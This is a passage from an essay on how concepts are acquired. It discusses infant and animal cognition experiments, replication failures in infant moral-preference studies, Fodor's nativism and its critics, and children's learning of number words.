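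Evidence from newborns also bears on CAUSE. Elena Mascalzoni and colleagues found that newborns looked longer at displays like Michotte's, in which one shape seems to launch another, than at similar displays that do not look causal to adults. Hume's account, on which the impression of causing comes only after seeing many similar collisions, cannot explain this. But the newborns may only have had a visual preference for one kind of motion.

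### What looking times can and cannot show

Most of this evidence comes from measuring how long infants look. They look longer at what is new or unexpected, so the method works only if the experimenter knows which outcome would be more novel to a baby who lacks the knowledge in question.

The drawbridge experiment shows how difficult it can be to infer what infants represent from how long they look. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman let five-month-olds watch a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they were bored. They then put a box behind the screen. In one event the screen stopped where it would have met the box, which was a new motion. In the other it swung through all 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the familiar but impossible motion, and the researchers concluded that the infants knew the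 hidden box was still there. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues argued that infants like watching things move, and the full swing contains more movement. In their version, infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not there was a box.

Spelke's experiments with the rod are less open to this objection, because infants' preference for the two pieces depended on how the rod had moved beforehand. The experiments on agents also compared infants' responses to the same test event after different earlier events. These controls make it likely that infants represented something about the hidden rod or the purpose of the reach.

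Looking-time results do not settle what kind of representation infants have. Spelke once thought that infants reason about objects much as adults do when they think about mechanics. She gave up this view after Brian Scholl and others found that adults track objects with an unconscious system that has the same limits as the infant one and works separately from deliberate reasoning. Long looking shows that some part of the infant's mind registered a discrepancy, but a visual system could do that even if the infant could not think about objects.

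### Chicks, monkeys and faces

Researchers can't ethically control everything a human baby sees, but they can with chicks, which walk on the day they hatch. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks with a red cardboard triangle, to which the chicks became attached as they would to a mother. Given a choice, the chicks approached a triangle partly hidden by a bar rather than separate fragments of one, though they had never seen one thing hide another. Margolis and Laurence use the result against Piaget's theory of stages, since chicks represent hidden objects without going through the stages.

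Chicks' object recognition still depends on what they see. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks lived in chambers containing a single virtual object on a screen, while computers recorded their behaviour day and night for up to two weeks. Chicks that saw an object with coloured surfaces could later recognise it, but those that saw a line drawing of the same object could not. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* then simulated such chambers and trained artificial neural networks on what a chick would have seen in them. The networks had no mechanisms specific to objects, yet they developed recognition skills like those of the chicks. Recognising a particular object from new angles may therefore need only general learning from a little ordinary experience.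 The chicks' perception of hidden objects is harder to explain this way.

Vallortigara reports in *Born Knowing* that newborn chicks and human babies are drawn to three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, but not to the same blobs upside down. They also prefer dots that move like a walking animal to dots that move rigidly or at random. These preferences are crude enough to extend to other species. Lorenzi and Vallortigara (2021) found that chicks respond to schematic faces and even to pictures of human ones, and human newborns are as interested in a walking hen as in a walking person.

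Experiments on monkeys that grew up without seeing faces appear to conflict. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques whose keepers wore masks for a year and kept them from seeing other monkeys. The macaques developed brain regions for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, but none for faces. After later exposure to faces, their responses to them still never became as strong as those of other monkeys. But according to *Face processing in animal models*, Japanese macaques that had seen no faces for several months still preferred pictures of faces to other pictures. After seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, they preferred the kind they had seen.

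The two findings are compatible if monkeys start with a rough tendency to look at faces and need to see many of them before a region of the brain becomes specialised. Adam's injury shows that brain damage on the first day of life can prevent skill with faces from developing, and the monkeys raised by masked keepers show that lack of experience can too. We can't tell from either fact alone how much of the mature ability is innate. A tendency to look at three blobs also requires much less than having the concept FACE.

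*In Defense of Nativism* includes a general argument for extending findings about chicks, rats and desert ants to humans. Animals have many specialised learning systems, and people are animals, so people probably have some too. *Infer with care*, published in *Mind & Language* in 2019, rejects this argument, partly to draw lessons about how to use animal evidence. Evolution gave people an unusually long childhood and a rare ability to learn from one another, so the proportion of innate systems in other animals is a poor guide to the proportion in us. The argument is stronger when it concerns one system at a time, as when toddlers and rats make the same mistake in a rectangular room.

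### Do infants have OR and NOT?

Psychologists test for the concepts NOT and OR with the disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". In a simple version, they hide a sticker in one of two cups and show the child that one is empty. Two-year-olds pick the other cup, but they may only be avoiding the empty one.

Shilpa Mody and Carey used four cups in two pairs to rule this out. They hid one sticker in cup A or B and another in C or D, then showed that A was empty. B must then have a sticker, while C and D each have a one-half chance of having one. A child who avoids the empty cup, or thinks of each remaining cup as one that might have a sticker, would choose B a third of the time, while a child who reasons from "A or B" would choose it every time. Children aged three and over did well, but those aged two and a half did not choose B reliably.

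Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found signs of reasoning by elimination in 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years. Whether learning a new word, learning a fact about a person or finding out who had won a race, the toddlers considered the alternatives and rejected one before settling on the other. Because this strategy appeared in such different situations, the researchers suggest that toddlers have a general-purpose logical tool.

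Infants who cannot yet talk also reason by exclusion. In a 2018 experiment by Cesana-Arlotti and others, infants of 12 and 19 months saw two different objects with identical tops go behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top showing. When the other came into view, the infants could work out what was in the cup, and they looked longer if it held the wrong object. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* describes infants using the same kind of inference to identify what a person was reaching for, and so learn what that person liked.

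Infants who don't yet have the words "or" and "not" could identify the object in the cup without the concepts OR and NOT, by keeping two candidates in mind and deleting one. Deleting a candidate has the same effect as applying NOT to it, but doesn't require a symbol that can also appear in the thought that it isn't raining. The toddlers' success in three unrelated situations makes this explanation less likely for them, but they already hear "no" and "not" constantly, so they could have got the concept from language.

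Animals help here because they have no words for logical concepts. *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* lists evidence for negation or the disjunctive syllogism in great apes, baboons and grey parrots. If the animals use NOT in these inferences, the concept does not come from language, but if they use a simpler process, infants may be using it too. Concepts such as ALL probably come later. Jean-Rémy Hochmann found that infants can learn the pattern in short strings of identical syllables, such as "pi pi pi", and notice when the last syllable differs. They fail with strings of five or six syllables, apparently because they remember the individual syllables and cannot represent that all of them are the same.

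### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants judge how others behave. The infants watched a wooden character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If infants had no preference, the chance of all 12 choosing the helper would be about 1 in 4,000. Many studies followed, and some researchers took the results as evidence of an innate basis for moral concepts.

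Other laboratories have struggled to replicate the finding that infants prefer helpers to hinderers. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice tried to replicate a puppet-show experiment in which 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, and neither time found a reliable preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

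The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports data from 567 infants, aged five and a half to ten and a half months, at 37 laboratories on five continents. Of those who saw the climber, 49 per cent chose the helper. In a control condition, in which the characters pushed an inanimate object, 56 per cent chose the one that had pushed it up.

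This is strong evidence against a robust preference for helpers in that age group, at least with videos of the hill. Some researchers still think the preference is real but small, or that it depends on live puppets or on age. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a 2026 study, found that looking preference, but the infants did not reliably evaluate characters who sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. Spelke had already doubted that the original results showed a social judgement, because infants may look at or touch a helper out of curiosity when it ends a series of failures and frees the climber to do something new.

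The failure does not undermine all the findings from watching babies. The evidence about objects comes from looking and reaching, from newborns and older infants, and from chicks as well as people. But the failure is a good reason to give less weight to striking claims that rest on a dozen infants in one laboratory, including some claims about what newborns understand of other people. Spelke accepts that the only reproducible evidence that newborns imitate comes from mouth movements.

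### Could infants have learned it in a few months?

In *Rational constructivism, statistical inference, and core cognition*, Xu (2011) argues that it is too soon to conclude that core knowledge is innate, because infants may be able to acquire the biases that guide their later learning. She and her colleagues have found that infants are good at statistical inference. In one experiment, eight-month-olds saw a box of mostly white balls with a few red ones. They looked longer when an experimenter with closed eyes took out mostly red balls.

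Infants can also learn at a more general level. Kathryn Dewar and Xu showed nine-month-olds an experimenter taking objects out of several boxes. Every object from a given box had the same shape. When two objects from a new box had different shapes, the infants looked longer, although they had seen nothing from that box before. They had apparently learned that the objects in any one box share a shape. If infants could learn in this way that objects move continuously, or that people reach efficiently, before a psychologist tested them, their expectations would look innate.

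This is a serious possibility for agents. Poulin-Dubois (2011) argues in *How to build a baby* that infants construct their understanding of agency gradually. Three-month-olds normally don't expect a hand that has reached for one toy to keep reaching for it when the toys change places. But Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave some of them Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys, and after a few minutes of practice these infants responded when the hand reached for a different toy. Acting themselves seems to have helped them understand the actions of others. A nativist can reply that the mittens drew on an innate readiness to see actions as having goals, since three-month-olds also learn quickly from watching, but the infants did not have the expectation before the training.

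Infants have less time to learn to represent objects. The newborns who saw a complete rod were at most a few days old. They could not have seen one object hide another in the womb, though experience there may involve more than people once assumed. Before mice open their eyes, waves of activity spread through their visual system in patterns like those that walking forward will later produce. Spelke suspects that similar activity prepares infants to represent objects. Such activity shapes the brain but carries no information about the outside world, so by Carruthers's standard the result is not learned. The infants in the statistical experiments also had to represent balls and boxes as separate things before they could count them. Xu's proposal is therefore most convincing as an account of how infants extend the representations they start with, and she has not shown that they could start without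 any representation of objects.

### Is core knowledge too little, and is it conceptual?

Margolis and Laurence agree with Spelke that infants have abstract representations in all six domains, but they think six systems are too few. Much of what belongs in the acquisition base might not appear at birth or form a system. Their candidates include isolated concepts, biases of attention, links between systems, and ways of representing basic distinctions, such as the one between an individual and a kind. They also think an innate system for one, two and three would fill gaps in Spelke's account of number.

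Spelke does not want to add more, partly because newborns show no sign of more and partly because of what she calls the curse of a compositional mind. The more concepts a learner can combine, the more hypotheses it has to choose among. The creature would have this problem if it gained SWEET.

Margolis and Laurence reply that starting with fewer concepts does not lift the curse. A learner with only sensory concepts could combine them forever without reaching the right hypothesis about anything abstract. Adults also have far more concepts than infants and still manage to learn. But adults have years of knowledge about which hypotheses are worth trying, which weakens the comparison. Margolis and Laurence suggest that innate principles could limit the infant's choices in a similar way. Those principles must also be in the acquisition base, however, so each added concept may require further additions.

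Whether core knowledge consists of concepts is a separate question. Spelke's systems operate independently and compete for attention. Young infants, for example, seem to see a movement either as an action on an object or as a social gesture, but not as both. Representations that cannot combine with those of other systems fail the generality constraint. Susan Carey suspects that core representations are also iconic, like maps, which show how things are arranged but have no symbol for NOT or ALL. If so, they would belong with perception and not be parts of thoughts in a language of thought.

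Margolis and Laurence are unworried, because their version of the dispute is about whether the acquisition base is rich, whatever one calls its contents. That is reasonable if the question is how much infants start with, but it does not solve Fodor's problem. A child whose visual system tracks objects, but who has no concept OBJECT that combines freely with other concepts, still has to acquire one. Spelke thinks language makes this possible, because words for people, places and things can go together in one sentence even when the core systems cannot combine the corresponding representations. But words can do this only if the child has already connected them with the right representations, and if the child does that by testing hypotheses, Fodor's argument applies again.

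## Can a new primitive be acquired without testing a hypothesis about it?

Fodor's argument assumes that learners get a new concept by using concepts they already have to state what it applies to. Having a concept means having a mental symbol with a meaning, so Laurence and Margolis instead ask what conditions give a symbol its meaning, and then how a mind could come to satisfy them. A mind can satisfy a condition without being able to state it, just as a child can come to weigh twenty kilograms without having the concept KILOGRAM.

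Sterelny and Block had made similar suggestions, but Laurence and Margolis think such writers usually present the idea as an advantage of their own theory of meaning. They think one can ask the question about any theory of meaning, and they ask it about Fodor's, which he designed for concepts without parts.

### Fodor's causal theory of meaning

A primitive concept has no parts to get its meaning from, so Fodor looks for its meaning in its relation to the world. Roughly, DOG means dog because dogs cause people to think DOG. But other things cause that thought too. A driver who sees a large cat dart across a dark road may think DOG. If every cause counted toward the meaning, DOG would mean dog-or-cat-on-a-dark-road, and nobody could misapply a concept.

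Fodor's solution is to ask which causal link depends on which. Cats on dark roads cause DOG only because dogs do. If dogs had no tendency to make the driver think DOG, a dimly lit cat would not either. But dogs would still cause DOG if nobody ever mistook a cat for one. On this theory, a symbol means dog if:

- dogs reliably cause it, and
- anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.

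These conditions don't require any particular belief about dogs, so people who disagree about almost everything to do with dogs can still share the concept. The theory also suggests that blind and sighted people have the same concept RED if red things ultimately control both their symbols, through sight for sighted people and through what others say for blind people.

One of the theory's well-known problems is that it struggles with concepts that apply to nothing, because nothing exists to cause them. Keil and Wilson (2000), in *The Concept Concept*, imagine a biologist who infers from a scrap of DNA in amber that an unknown mammal lived 20 million years ago, and calls it a "schmoo". Everyone who hears the story has the concept, but nobody could recognise a schmoo. Fodor could say that SCHMOO is complex, as he does about ROUND SQUARE, but then he needs a principled reason for treating DOORKNOB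 differently. Laurence and Margolis accept that their account of acquisition inherits such problems, but they use the theory only as an illustration.

### Sustaining mechanisms

Something in the mind has to connect the sight of a dog with the symbol DOG, and Laurence and Margolis call it a sustaining mechanism. It might be a memory of how dogs look, a scientific theory of dogs, or a habit of asking someone who knows. For RED, it might just be the way the eyes and brain respond to light. The mechanism maintains the link but is not part of the symbol's meaning, so two people can share the concept DOG even if different mechanisms sustain it.

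To acquire a primitive, then, the learner needs to build a sustaining mechanism for the symbol but does not need to build the symbol out of other symbols.

### A child meets an unfamiliar animal

Suppose a child sees a zebra for the first time. She takes it to be an animal because it moves by itself, or she hears someone use an unfamiliar noun for it. Her mind creates a new symbol that does not yet mean anything, and stores information with it, first the animal's shape and then its stripes, movements and sounds. From then on, things that look like the zebra activate the symbol.

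At this point the symbol would apply equally to a donkey painted with stripes. But the child also assumes that animals of one kind share a hidden essence that makes them look and behave as they do, even if she doesn't know what it is. If she discovered the paint, she would stop applying the symbol to the donkey. So, as Fodor's theory requires, painted donkeys activate the symbol only because zebras do, and not the other way round. The symbol now means zebra, although it has no parts. If she had met a lion instead, the same process would have given her the concept LION.

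The child never tests the hypothesis that her symbol applies to zebras. She may wonder whether this animal is the same kind as the one she saw last week, but that requires the concepts SAME and KIND, not ZEBRA. So the circularity Fodor found in the "flurg" experiment does not arise.

The account requires children to pay special attention to shape and to believe in essences, and there is some evidence for both. Nancy Soja, Carey and Spelke showed children aged two and a half an unfamiliar object, such as a T-shaped piece of brass pipe, and called it "my blicket". When the experimenter asked for the blicket, the children strongly preferred a T-shape in another material to scraps of the original metal. When the first item was a substance, they chose by material. In experiments by Barbara Landau and colleagues, three-year-olds taught that a U-shaped object was a "dax" accepted objects of the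 same shape 95 per cent of the time and objects of a different shape 60 per cent of the time.

Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine taking out a dog's blood and bones and leaving only the fur, or taking off the fur and leaving the rest. The children were more likely to say that losing its insides would change what the dog was or could do. For a jar, neither change seemed to matter much to them.

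These experiments support the parts of the account better than the account as a whole. The three-year-olds often accepted the wrong shapes, which suggests that shape is only a loose guide. Four-year-olds have known about dogs for years, and Laurence and Margolis report signs of essentialism only from about age two, when many children already have words for animals. The account also relies on much unlearned structure, which fits its authors' moderate nativism.

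### Does the child learn ZEBRA or merely acquire it?

Fodor replied in 2008 that someone can acquire a concept by learning a theory, without learning the concept itself. The ancient Greeks who thought that stars were holes in the heavens could still think about stars. Their theory connected their symbol with stars, but this seems to be an accident, because the theory was false. Someone could also acquire PLANET without learning anything, if being dropped on their head gave them a theory of the planets.

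Margolis and Laurence answer that because Fodor claimed concept learning was impossible, he needs to show that every case is a fluke, and showing that some are is not enough. The child who acquires ZEBRA has looked at zebras and recorded accurate information about them, using processes whose function is to record such information. Fodor also asked for a definition of learning that would include this case. They decline to give one, pointing out that Fodor, who denies that most everyday concepts have definitions, should not expect one here.

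This disagreement is partly about the word "learning". But Fodor also claims that experience can give someone a new primitive only by accident, and the zebra case counts against that claim whatever "learning" means. The child ends up with ZEBRA rather than some other concept because the information that controls the new symbol came from zebras.

### Which essence?

Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, accepts that someone could in principle learn a primitive this way but doubts that children do, because different kinds of thing have different kinds of essence. What makes something water is its microscopic structure. But if intelligent reptiles on a planet without mammals made a liquid chemically identical to cow's milk, Cain says it would not be milk, because milk has to come from an animal that produces it to feed its young. A child who assumes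 only that milk has some hidden essence has not settled whether her symbol applies to the reptiles' liquid.

The same problem arises with animals. Cain thinks that being a dog depends partly on a history of domestication, while being a rat does not, although rats have also lived alongside people for a long time. Parents rarely explain this difference, and children hear much the same things about both animals, for instance that they need water and that their young need milk. If children had to guess which kind of essence was relevant, they would often end up with different concepts from one another and from adults.

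This objection is weaker if children rely on other people. A child who uses her symbol for whatever adults call "milk" needs no opinion about its essence. It is also unclear whether most adults have a settled view about the reptiles' liquid, so the concept that children need to match may be vaguer than Cain supposes. But he is right that a sample and the assumption that it has some essence do not together determine a precise meaning.

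### Coining

Weiskopf's *The origins of concepts* describes a route to new primitives that makes more use of what the learner can already think. The learner judges that there is some kind of thing worth having a symbol for, identifies it by a description or by pointing, and then introduces a new symbol for whatever it is. Weiskopf calls this coining a concept. Detectives did something similar with a name when they called an unknown murderer Jack the Ripper.

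In his example, a girl who sees her father shave can think of THE KIND OF THING DADDY USES ON HIS FACE EVERY MORNING. She coins the symbol RAZOR for that kind of thing. The description determines what RAZOR refers to but does not become part of RAZOR. If her father grows a beard, RAZOR still means razor, and she may forget how she acquired the concept.

Coining would explain how people blind from birth could get a primitive concept of yellow from conversation. They could pick out the colour as the one that others call "yellow", coin YELLOW for it, and keep the concept even if they forgot the word.

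Weiskopf thinks that words often prompt children to coin concepts. Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds did not treat a duck and a shoe as two things, but Xu later found that even nine-month-olds treated a duck and a ball as two things if they heard a different word for each. They did not if they heard the same word for both, or two different tones. Sandra Waxman and colleagues asked preschool children to sort pictures into broad groups such as animals and food. The children had difficulty until the experimenter gave them a new noun for a group. Weiskopf suggests that such a child reasons that the adult must have noticed something the pictures have in common, coins a symbol for it, and then tries to find out what the common feature is.

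The results fit this explanation, but they do not show that the children gained a concept. The new noun may have drawn their attention to a grouping they could already represent, since preschool children know something about animals and food.

On Weiskopf's view, coining is a kind of learning because it depends on evidence. A learner who sees no reason to think the pictures have anything in common has no reason to coin a symbol. Someone who got the same symbol by swallowing a pill would not have been responding to evidence.

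Weiskopf concedes that coining can add new symbols only to categories that the inner language already has. Coining can add another noun or adjective but not a new rule of reasoning, so it could not give the concept NOT to a mind that had no way of reasoning with negation.

### Meaning from inference

The causal theory also fits logical concepts badly, since there are no *ands* in the world to cause AND. According to inferential role theories, a symbol gets its meaning from the way people reason with it. Someone who has AND is ready to infer "P and Q" from P and Q, and to infer P from "P and Q". On these theories, any symbol that people use this way means *and*. To acquire the concept, a mind would have to start using a symbol this way, but would not have to describe the pattern to itself.

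An inferential-role account also fits concepts that people acquire in groups, like those Block encountered in his physics course. Keil and Wilson give the example of a young child who thinks an uncle is any friendly man of a certain age. When the child grasps that an uncle is a parent's brother, they almost immediately revise AUNT, GRANDMOTHER and COUSIN as well. If each concept had its own independent link to the world, it would be odd for them all to change at once. Fodor could say that a single theory of families sustains all the links without being part of any of the concepts. Keil and Wilson call this reply inelegant at best, but it is consistent.

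Fodor's main objection, which Block's physics example already faced, is that people with different beliefs cannot share a concept unless the theory says which inferences matter. Laurence and Margolis discuss Christopher Peacocke's proposal that the relevant inferences are those people find compelling without deriving them from anything else. But deeply held beliefs can be compelling in the same way, and nobody thinks they all belong to the meaning. It is also hard to find a small set of inferences that would distinguish CAT from DOG. Inferential role is therefore most promising for logical concepts, where the important inferences are few and people agree on them.

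Block thinks that inference supplies only part of a concept's meaning, and that causal links to the world supply the rest. He would therefore also need an account of sustaining mechanisms for CAT and DOG.

### The indigo bunting

Carey has argued that some animals learn new primitives. Her example is the indigo bunting, a North American songbird that migrates at night and steers by the stars. Around 1970 the biologist Stephen Emlen raised young buntings by hand. He showed some of them a planetarium sky that turned around the Pole Star, as the real sky does, and others a sky that turned around Betelgeuse, a star in Orion. In autumn, when the birds were ready to fly south, he tested them under a sky that did not move. The birds that had seen the normal sky headed away from the Pole Star, and the others headed away from Betelgeuse.

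The birds had therefore learned from the movement of the stars which part of the sky to treat as north. Inheriting this knowledge would be of little use, because the Earth's axis wobbles slowly and the stars that mark north change over thousands of years. Carey thinks the bird gained a new representation from evidence, through a specialised mechanism that does not form or test hypotheses.

One can also describe the bunting as filling in a blank. The bird must already be able to register positions among the stars, detect which one the others turn around, and fly away from that position in autumn. It learns from experience only which position that is. On this description, the bird learns something closer to a fact than to a concept. Weiskopf says something similar about newly hatched chicks, which have an unlearned template for what a mother looks like and have to learn which object is their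 mother.

The bunting may also lack a concept of north. As far as the experiments show, it uses the representation only for steering, and nothing suggests that it can combine the representation with others as the generality constraint requires. The case is good evidence that an animal can learn something important without testing hypotheses, but much weaker evidence that learning can add a primitive to a language of thought.

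### Why doorknobs?

Fodor's own solution was that people acquire primitives without learning them. In 1998 he proposed that acquiring a concept consists in becoming "locked" to a property, so that the property controls the symbol in the way his causal theory describes. This process might be one for neuroscience rather than psychology to explain, like the growth of nerve cells. As Japola-DesVergnes explains, Fodor can then say that acquiring RED requires nothing innate except senses that make red things look as they do. Senses are not concepts, so RED would not be innate.

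Fodor saw that this creates a problem. People usually get the concept DOORKNOB from experience of doorknobs. Hypothesis testing would explain this, because doorknobs are good evidence about doorknobs. But if experience merely sets off a process in the brain, there seems to be no reason why it should take doorknobs to set it off. Stainton and Viger (2000) compare concepts with antibodies, which a person can get by meeting the germ they fit, but also from breast milk or an injection. They ask why nobody gets CARBURETOR from breast milk or bad steak tartare.

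Fodor answers that to be a doorknob is to have the property that human minds lock on to after experience with typical doorknobs. Being a doorknob is then rather like being funny, which plausibly depends on how people respond. If things count as doorknobs because they give people the concept DOORKNOB, it is no surprise that people get that concept from doorknobs. Fodor does not extend this account to the kinds that scientists study, such as gold, which would exist whatever human minds were like.

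Japola-DesVergnes objects that anyone who thinks people test hypotheses faces the same problem as Fodor, because they also have to explain why people form hypotheses about doorknobs when they see doorknobs and not when they see cats. The obvious answer is that seeing a doorknob gives people information about doorknobs. Margolis and Laurence can give this answer because their learner stores the information and uses it to control a symbol, but Fodor cannot because he has said that the process is not psychological.

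Stainton and Viger ask what else could connect the brain with doorknobs. If a single doorknob sets off the connection, people must have a built-in disposition to respond to doorknobs, which is what Fodor used to mean by an innate concept. If the connection grows stronger each time someone applies DOORKNOB to a doorknob, they must already have DOORKNOB. A better suggestion is that doorknobs repeatedly activate a brain structure that initially has no meaning. Stainton and Viger agree that this would work, provided the structure already belongs to a system of meaningful symbols with rules for combining them. Fodor could not accept that condition because he holds that having one concept never requires having any others.

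This is a minor concession for anyone else. A child who acquires ZEBRA also starts with a meaningless symbol in a mind that already has concepts, and few people would be surprised that nobody acquires ZEBRA as their only concept.

### Stereotypes and attractors

In *LOT 2*, Fodor added that people first learn a stereotype, a statistical summary of what typical examples are like. The brain then moves from the stereotype to the concept by a process he described as "a kind of thing that our sort of brain just does". He compared concepts with attractors, states a physical system tends to settle into. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Similarly, a brain that has learned the doorknob stereotype is close enough to DOORKNOB to settle into it.

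This explains why experience of typical examples helps people acquire concepts. It also lets Fodor keep his view that concepts are not stereotypes, since the stereotype is where the marble starts and the concept is the bottom of the bowl.

Margolis and Laurence think Fodor's account is unworkable. He says that people learn stereotypes and that all learning is hypothesis testing. By his own reasoning, a learner would already need the stereotype to frame the hypothesis that identifies it. If he replies that people learn stereotypes in some other way, his critics can say that people learn concepts that way too. He seems unable to avoid this problem without giving up his 2008 argument against concept learning.

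Their other objections concern the influence of culture and theory. People who grow up around the same illnesses can acquire quite different concepts of health. Medieval Europeans, unlike most Europeans today, thought of health in terms of humours, bodily fluids that had to be kept in balance. Everyone sees things fall, but only people who have encountered Newton's ideas acquire his concept of gravity. Nobody alive has experienced purgatory, so people must acquire PURGATORY by understanding stories and sermons about it.

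Fodor might answer that people in different cultures learn different stereotypes and so fall into different attractors. Margolis and Laurence reply with cases in which the stereotypes are much the same or missing. Speakers of different languages largely agree about the best examples of basic colours, but draw the boundaries in different places. Many people have much the same stereotype for gerbils as for hamsters, yet have both concepts. People who know little chemistry may have no stereotype for MOLECULE.

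The colour case is not conclusive, because a stereotype could include how much a colour varies as well as its best example. GERBIL and HAMSTER are harder for Fodor, since starting from the same stereotype should lead to the same concept. He could say that the two words make the difference, but then people acquire the concepts partly by hearing and understanding words, so the process is psychological after all.

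### New content or only a new label?

Weiskopf argues that RAZOR gives the girl more than a new label for things she could already think about, because the symbol and her description stand for different properties. Being what Daddy uses on his face is not the same as being a razor, even if the same things currently have both properties. Similarly, someone could pick out every cat by pointing to each in thought, "that one or that one or that one", without having CAT. If a mind's expressive power depends on which properties it can represent directly, coining a new symbol increases that power.

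The world of eight kinds of object shows how modest this increase can be. The creature that has only RED, CIRCLE, SMALL and its operators cannot coin SWEET, because none of its formulas singles out sweet things. If it gains a teacher and the concepts it needs to think of THE PROPERTY THE TEACHER CALLS "SWEET", it can coin SWEET, but that description already distinguishes the sweet circle from the other one. Unlike the description, the new symbol would still apply to sweet things if the teacher started using the word for something else. A creature with the concept ACTUALLY would not need a new symbol for that, since it could think of the property that the teacher actually calls "sweet". So coining supplies a primitive that is simpler and more durable than the description, but it lets the mind pick out little that its descriptions could not already pick out.

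ZEBRA is a better case of new content, if the child can acquire it without first describing zebras to herself. On Weiskopf's account she must describe them, because she has to judge that there is a kind of thing worth naming. Laurence and Margolis's account requires no such judgment. The child's perceptual system records how the animal looks, and her assumption about essences can be a tendency to correct herself in certain ways, not a thought. No combination of her earlier concepts has to pick out zebras. Her biology may have determined in advance which kinds she could come to represent, as a defender of Fodor can say, but that shows only that she had the capacity for ZEBRA, not that she had the concept. Louis XIV had the capacity for SMARTPHONE in the same sense.

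Fodor's attractors might also supply new content, depending on whether a brain that would settle into DOORKNOB after the right experience already has that concept. By 2008 Fodor no longer insisted that such concepts are innate, so his remaining disagreement with Margolis and Laurence about primitives is mostly over whether acquiring them is a psychological process. On that question, Margolis and Laurence have the stronger argument.

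Acquiring a primitive through its inferential role could bring the largest gain. Without NOT, the creature cannot pick out most of the collections in its world, so it would gain a great deal if it began to use some symbol as people use NOT. But Block could already reason with NOT when he took his first physics course, so his example does not explain what would lead a mind without negation to start following the rules for NOT.

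## Do children build new concepts when they learn to count?

Many two-year-olds can recite the words from "one" to "ten" and touch a toy with each word, but hand over a random pile when someone asks them for five. By about age four, most can count out exactly five toys, or exactly eight. Psychologists have studied this change more closely than any other possible case of learning a new primitive. Carey thinks it gives children concepts, such as SEVEN, that they had no means of expressing before.

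Carey (2014) argues in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* that concepts like ZEBRA are much easier to acquire than concepts like SEVEN, because children's assumptions about animals give each new animal concept a role in advance. For SEVEN, the child has to create the role as well as the symbol, which takes a year and a half or more.

### What infants can represent about number

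Someone who tries to tap a table 28 times as fast as possible, saying "the" with every tap to prevent counting, will probably miss by a wide margin. Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the Origin of Concepts*, estimates that attempts at 28 would range from 14 to 40 taps, and attempts at 4 from 3 to 5. The tapping relies on the approximate number system, which represents the size of a collection by a quantity in the brain that grows with it. The system is less precise for larger numbers, so how easily people can tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio.

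Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke found the same pattern in infants about six months old. They showed arrays of dots until the infants lost interest, varying the size and spacing of the dots so that only number could distinguish the arrays. Infants who were bored with 8 dots looked longer at 16, and infants could also tell 16 from 32. They could not tell 8 from 12 or 16 from 24. Since 16 and 24 differ by eight dots, just as 8 and 16 do, the infants' success depended on the ratio.

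Infants track small numbers of objects in another way. In an experiment from Carey's laboratory, infants of 10 to 14 months watched an experimenter put objects into a box that the infants could reach into but not see into. When three went in, they kept reaching until they had found all three. When four went in, they did not keep looking after taking out one or two. They succeeded with three versus two but failed with four versus one, which is an easier ratio, so they were not relying on the approximate system. Carey concludes that infants keep one symbol in mind for each hidden object and have room for only about three.

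Neither system contains SEVEN. The approximate system cannot reliably separate seven from eight, and it does not represent eight as one more than seven. The object-tracking system can follow only three or four objects at once, and it has no symbol for number even within that range. As Carey (2011) explains in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, the object-tracking system represents three crackers as CRACKER, CRACKER, CRACKER. Number is only implicit in the way the system adds a symbol for each new object and compares two collections by pairing off their members. A shepherd who keeps one pebble for each sheep can tell whether a sheep is missing in the same way, although no pebble stands for a number.

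Carey adds a third early source, grammar. Children learn the difference between "a" and "some" before they are two, and some languages have special noun endings for exactly two or three things. But grammatical endings do not go as high as seven either.

### Asking for five pennies

Karen Wynn's "give me N" task, introduced in the early 1990s, is the usual test of what number words mean to a child. An experimenter puts out a pile of objects and asks the child for one, then for other numbers. Shortly after their second birthday, English-speaking children can recite a short count list, but *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* likens this to knowing a song or the alphabet. They soon learn to give one penny when asked for one. At this stage, when asked for two, three or five, they grab a handful, which is no bigger for "five" than for "two".

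Six to nine months later they learn "two", and some months after that "three". Some also learn "four" in this way. Then, usually between the ages of three and a half and four, they become able to count out any number on their list. Psychologists say these children know the cardinal principle, which is that the last word of a count gives the size of the collection.

Younger children's mistakes go beyond slips in counting. In Carey's account, children who hand over the wrong number of objects for "four" have to check by counting and then fix the number. Children who know the cardinal principle add or remove objects as needed. Younger children almost always add more, even if they have just counted six objects.

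The grammar of a child's language seems to affect the early stages. Chinese and Japanese do not mark plurals as English does, and children who speak them learn what "one" means several months later than English speakers, though they learn the count list just as early. Russian uses different noun endings with two, three and four than with five to ten. Russian children who know only "one" or "two" hand over smaller piles when asked for "three" or "four" than when asked for "five" or more.

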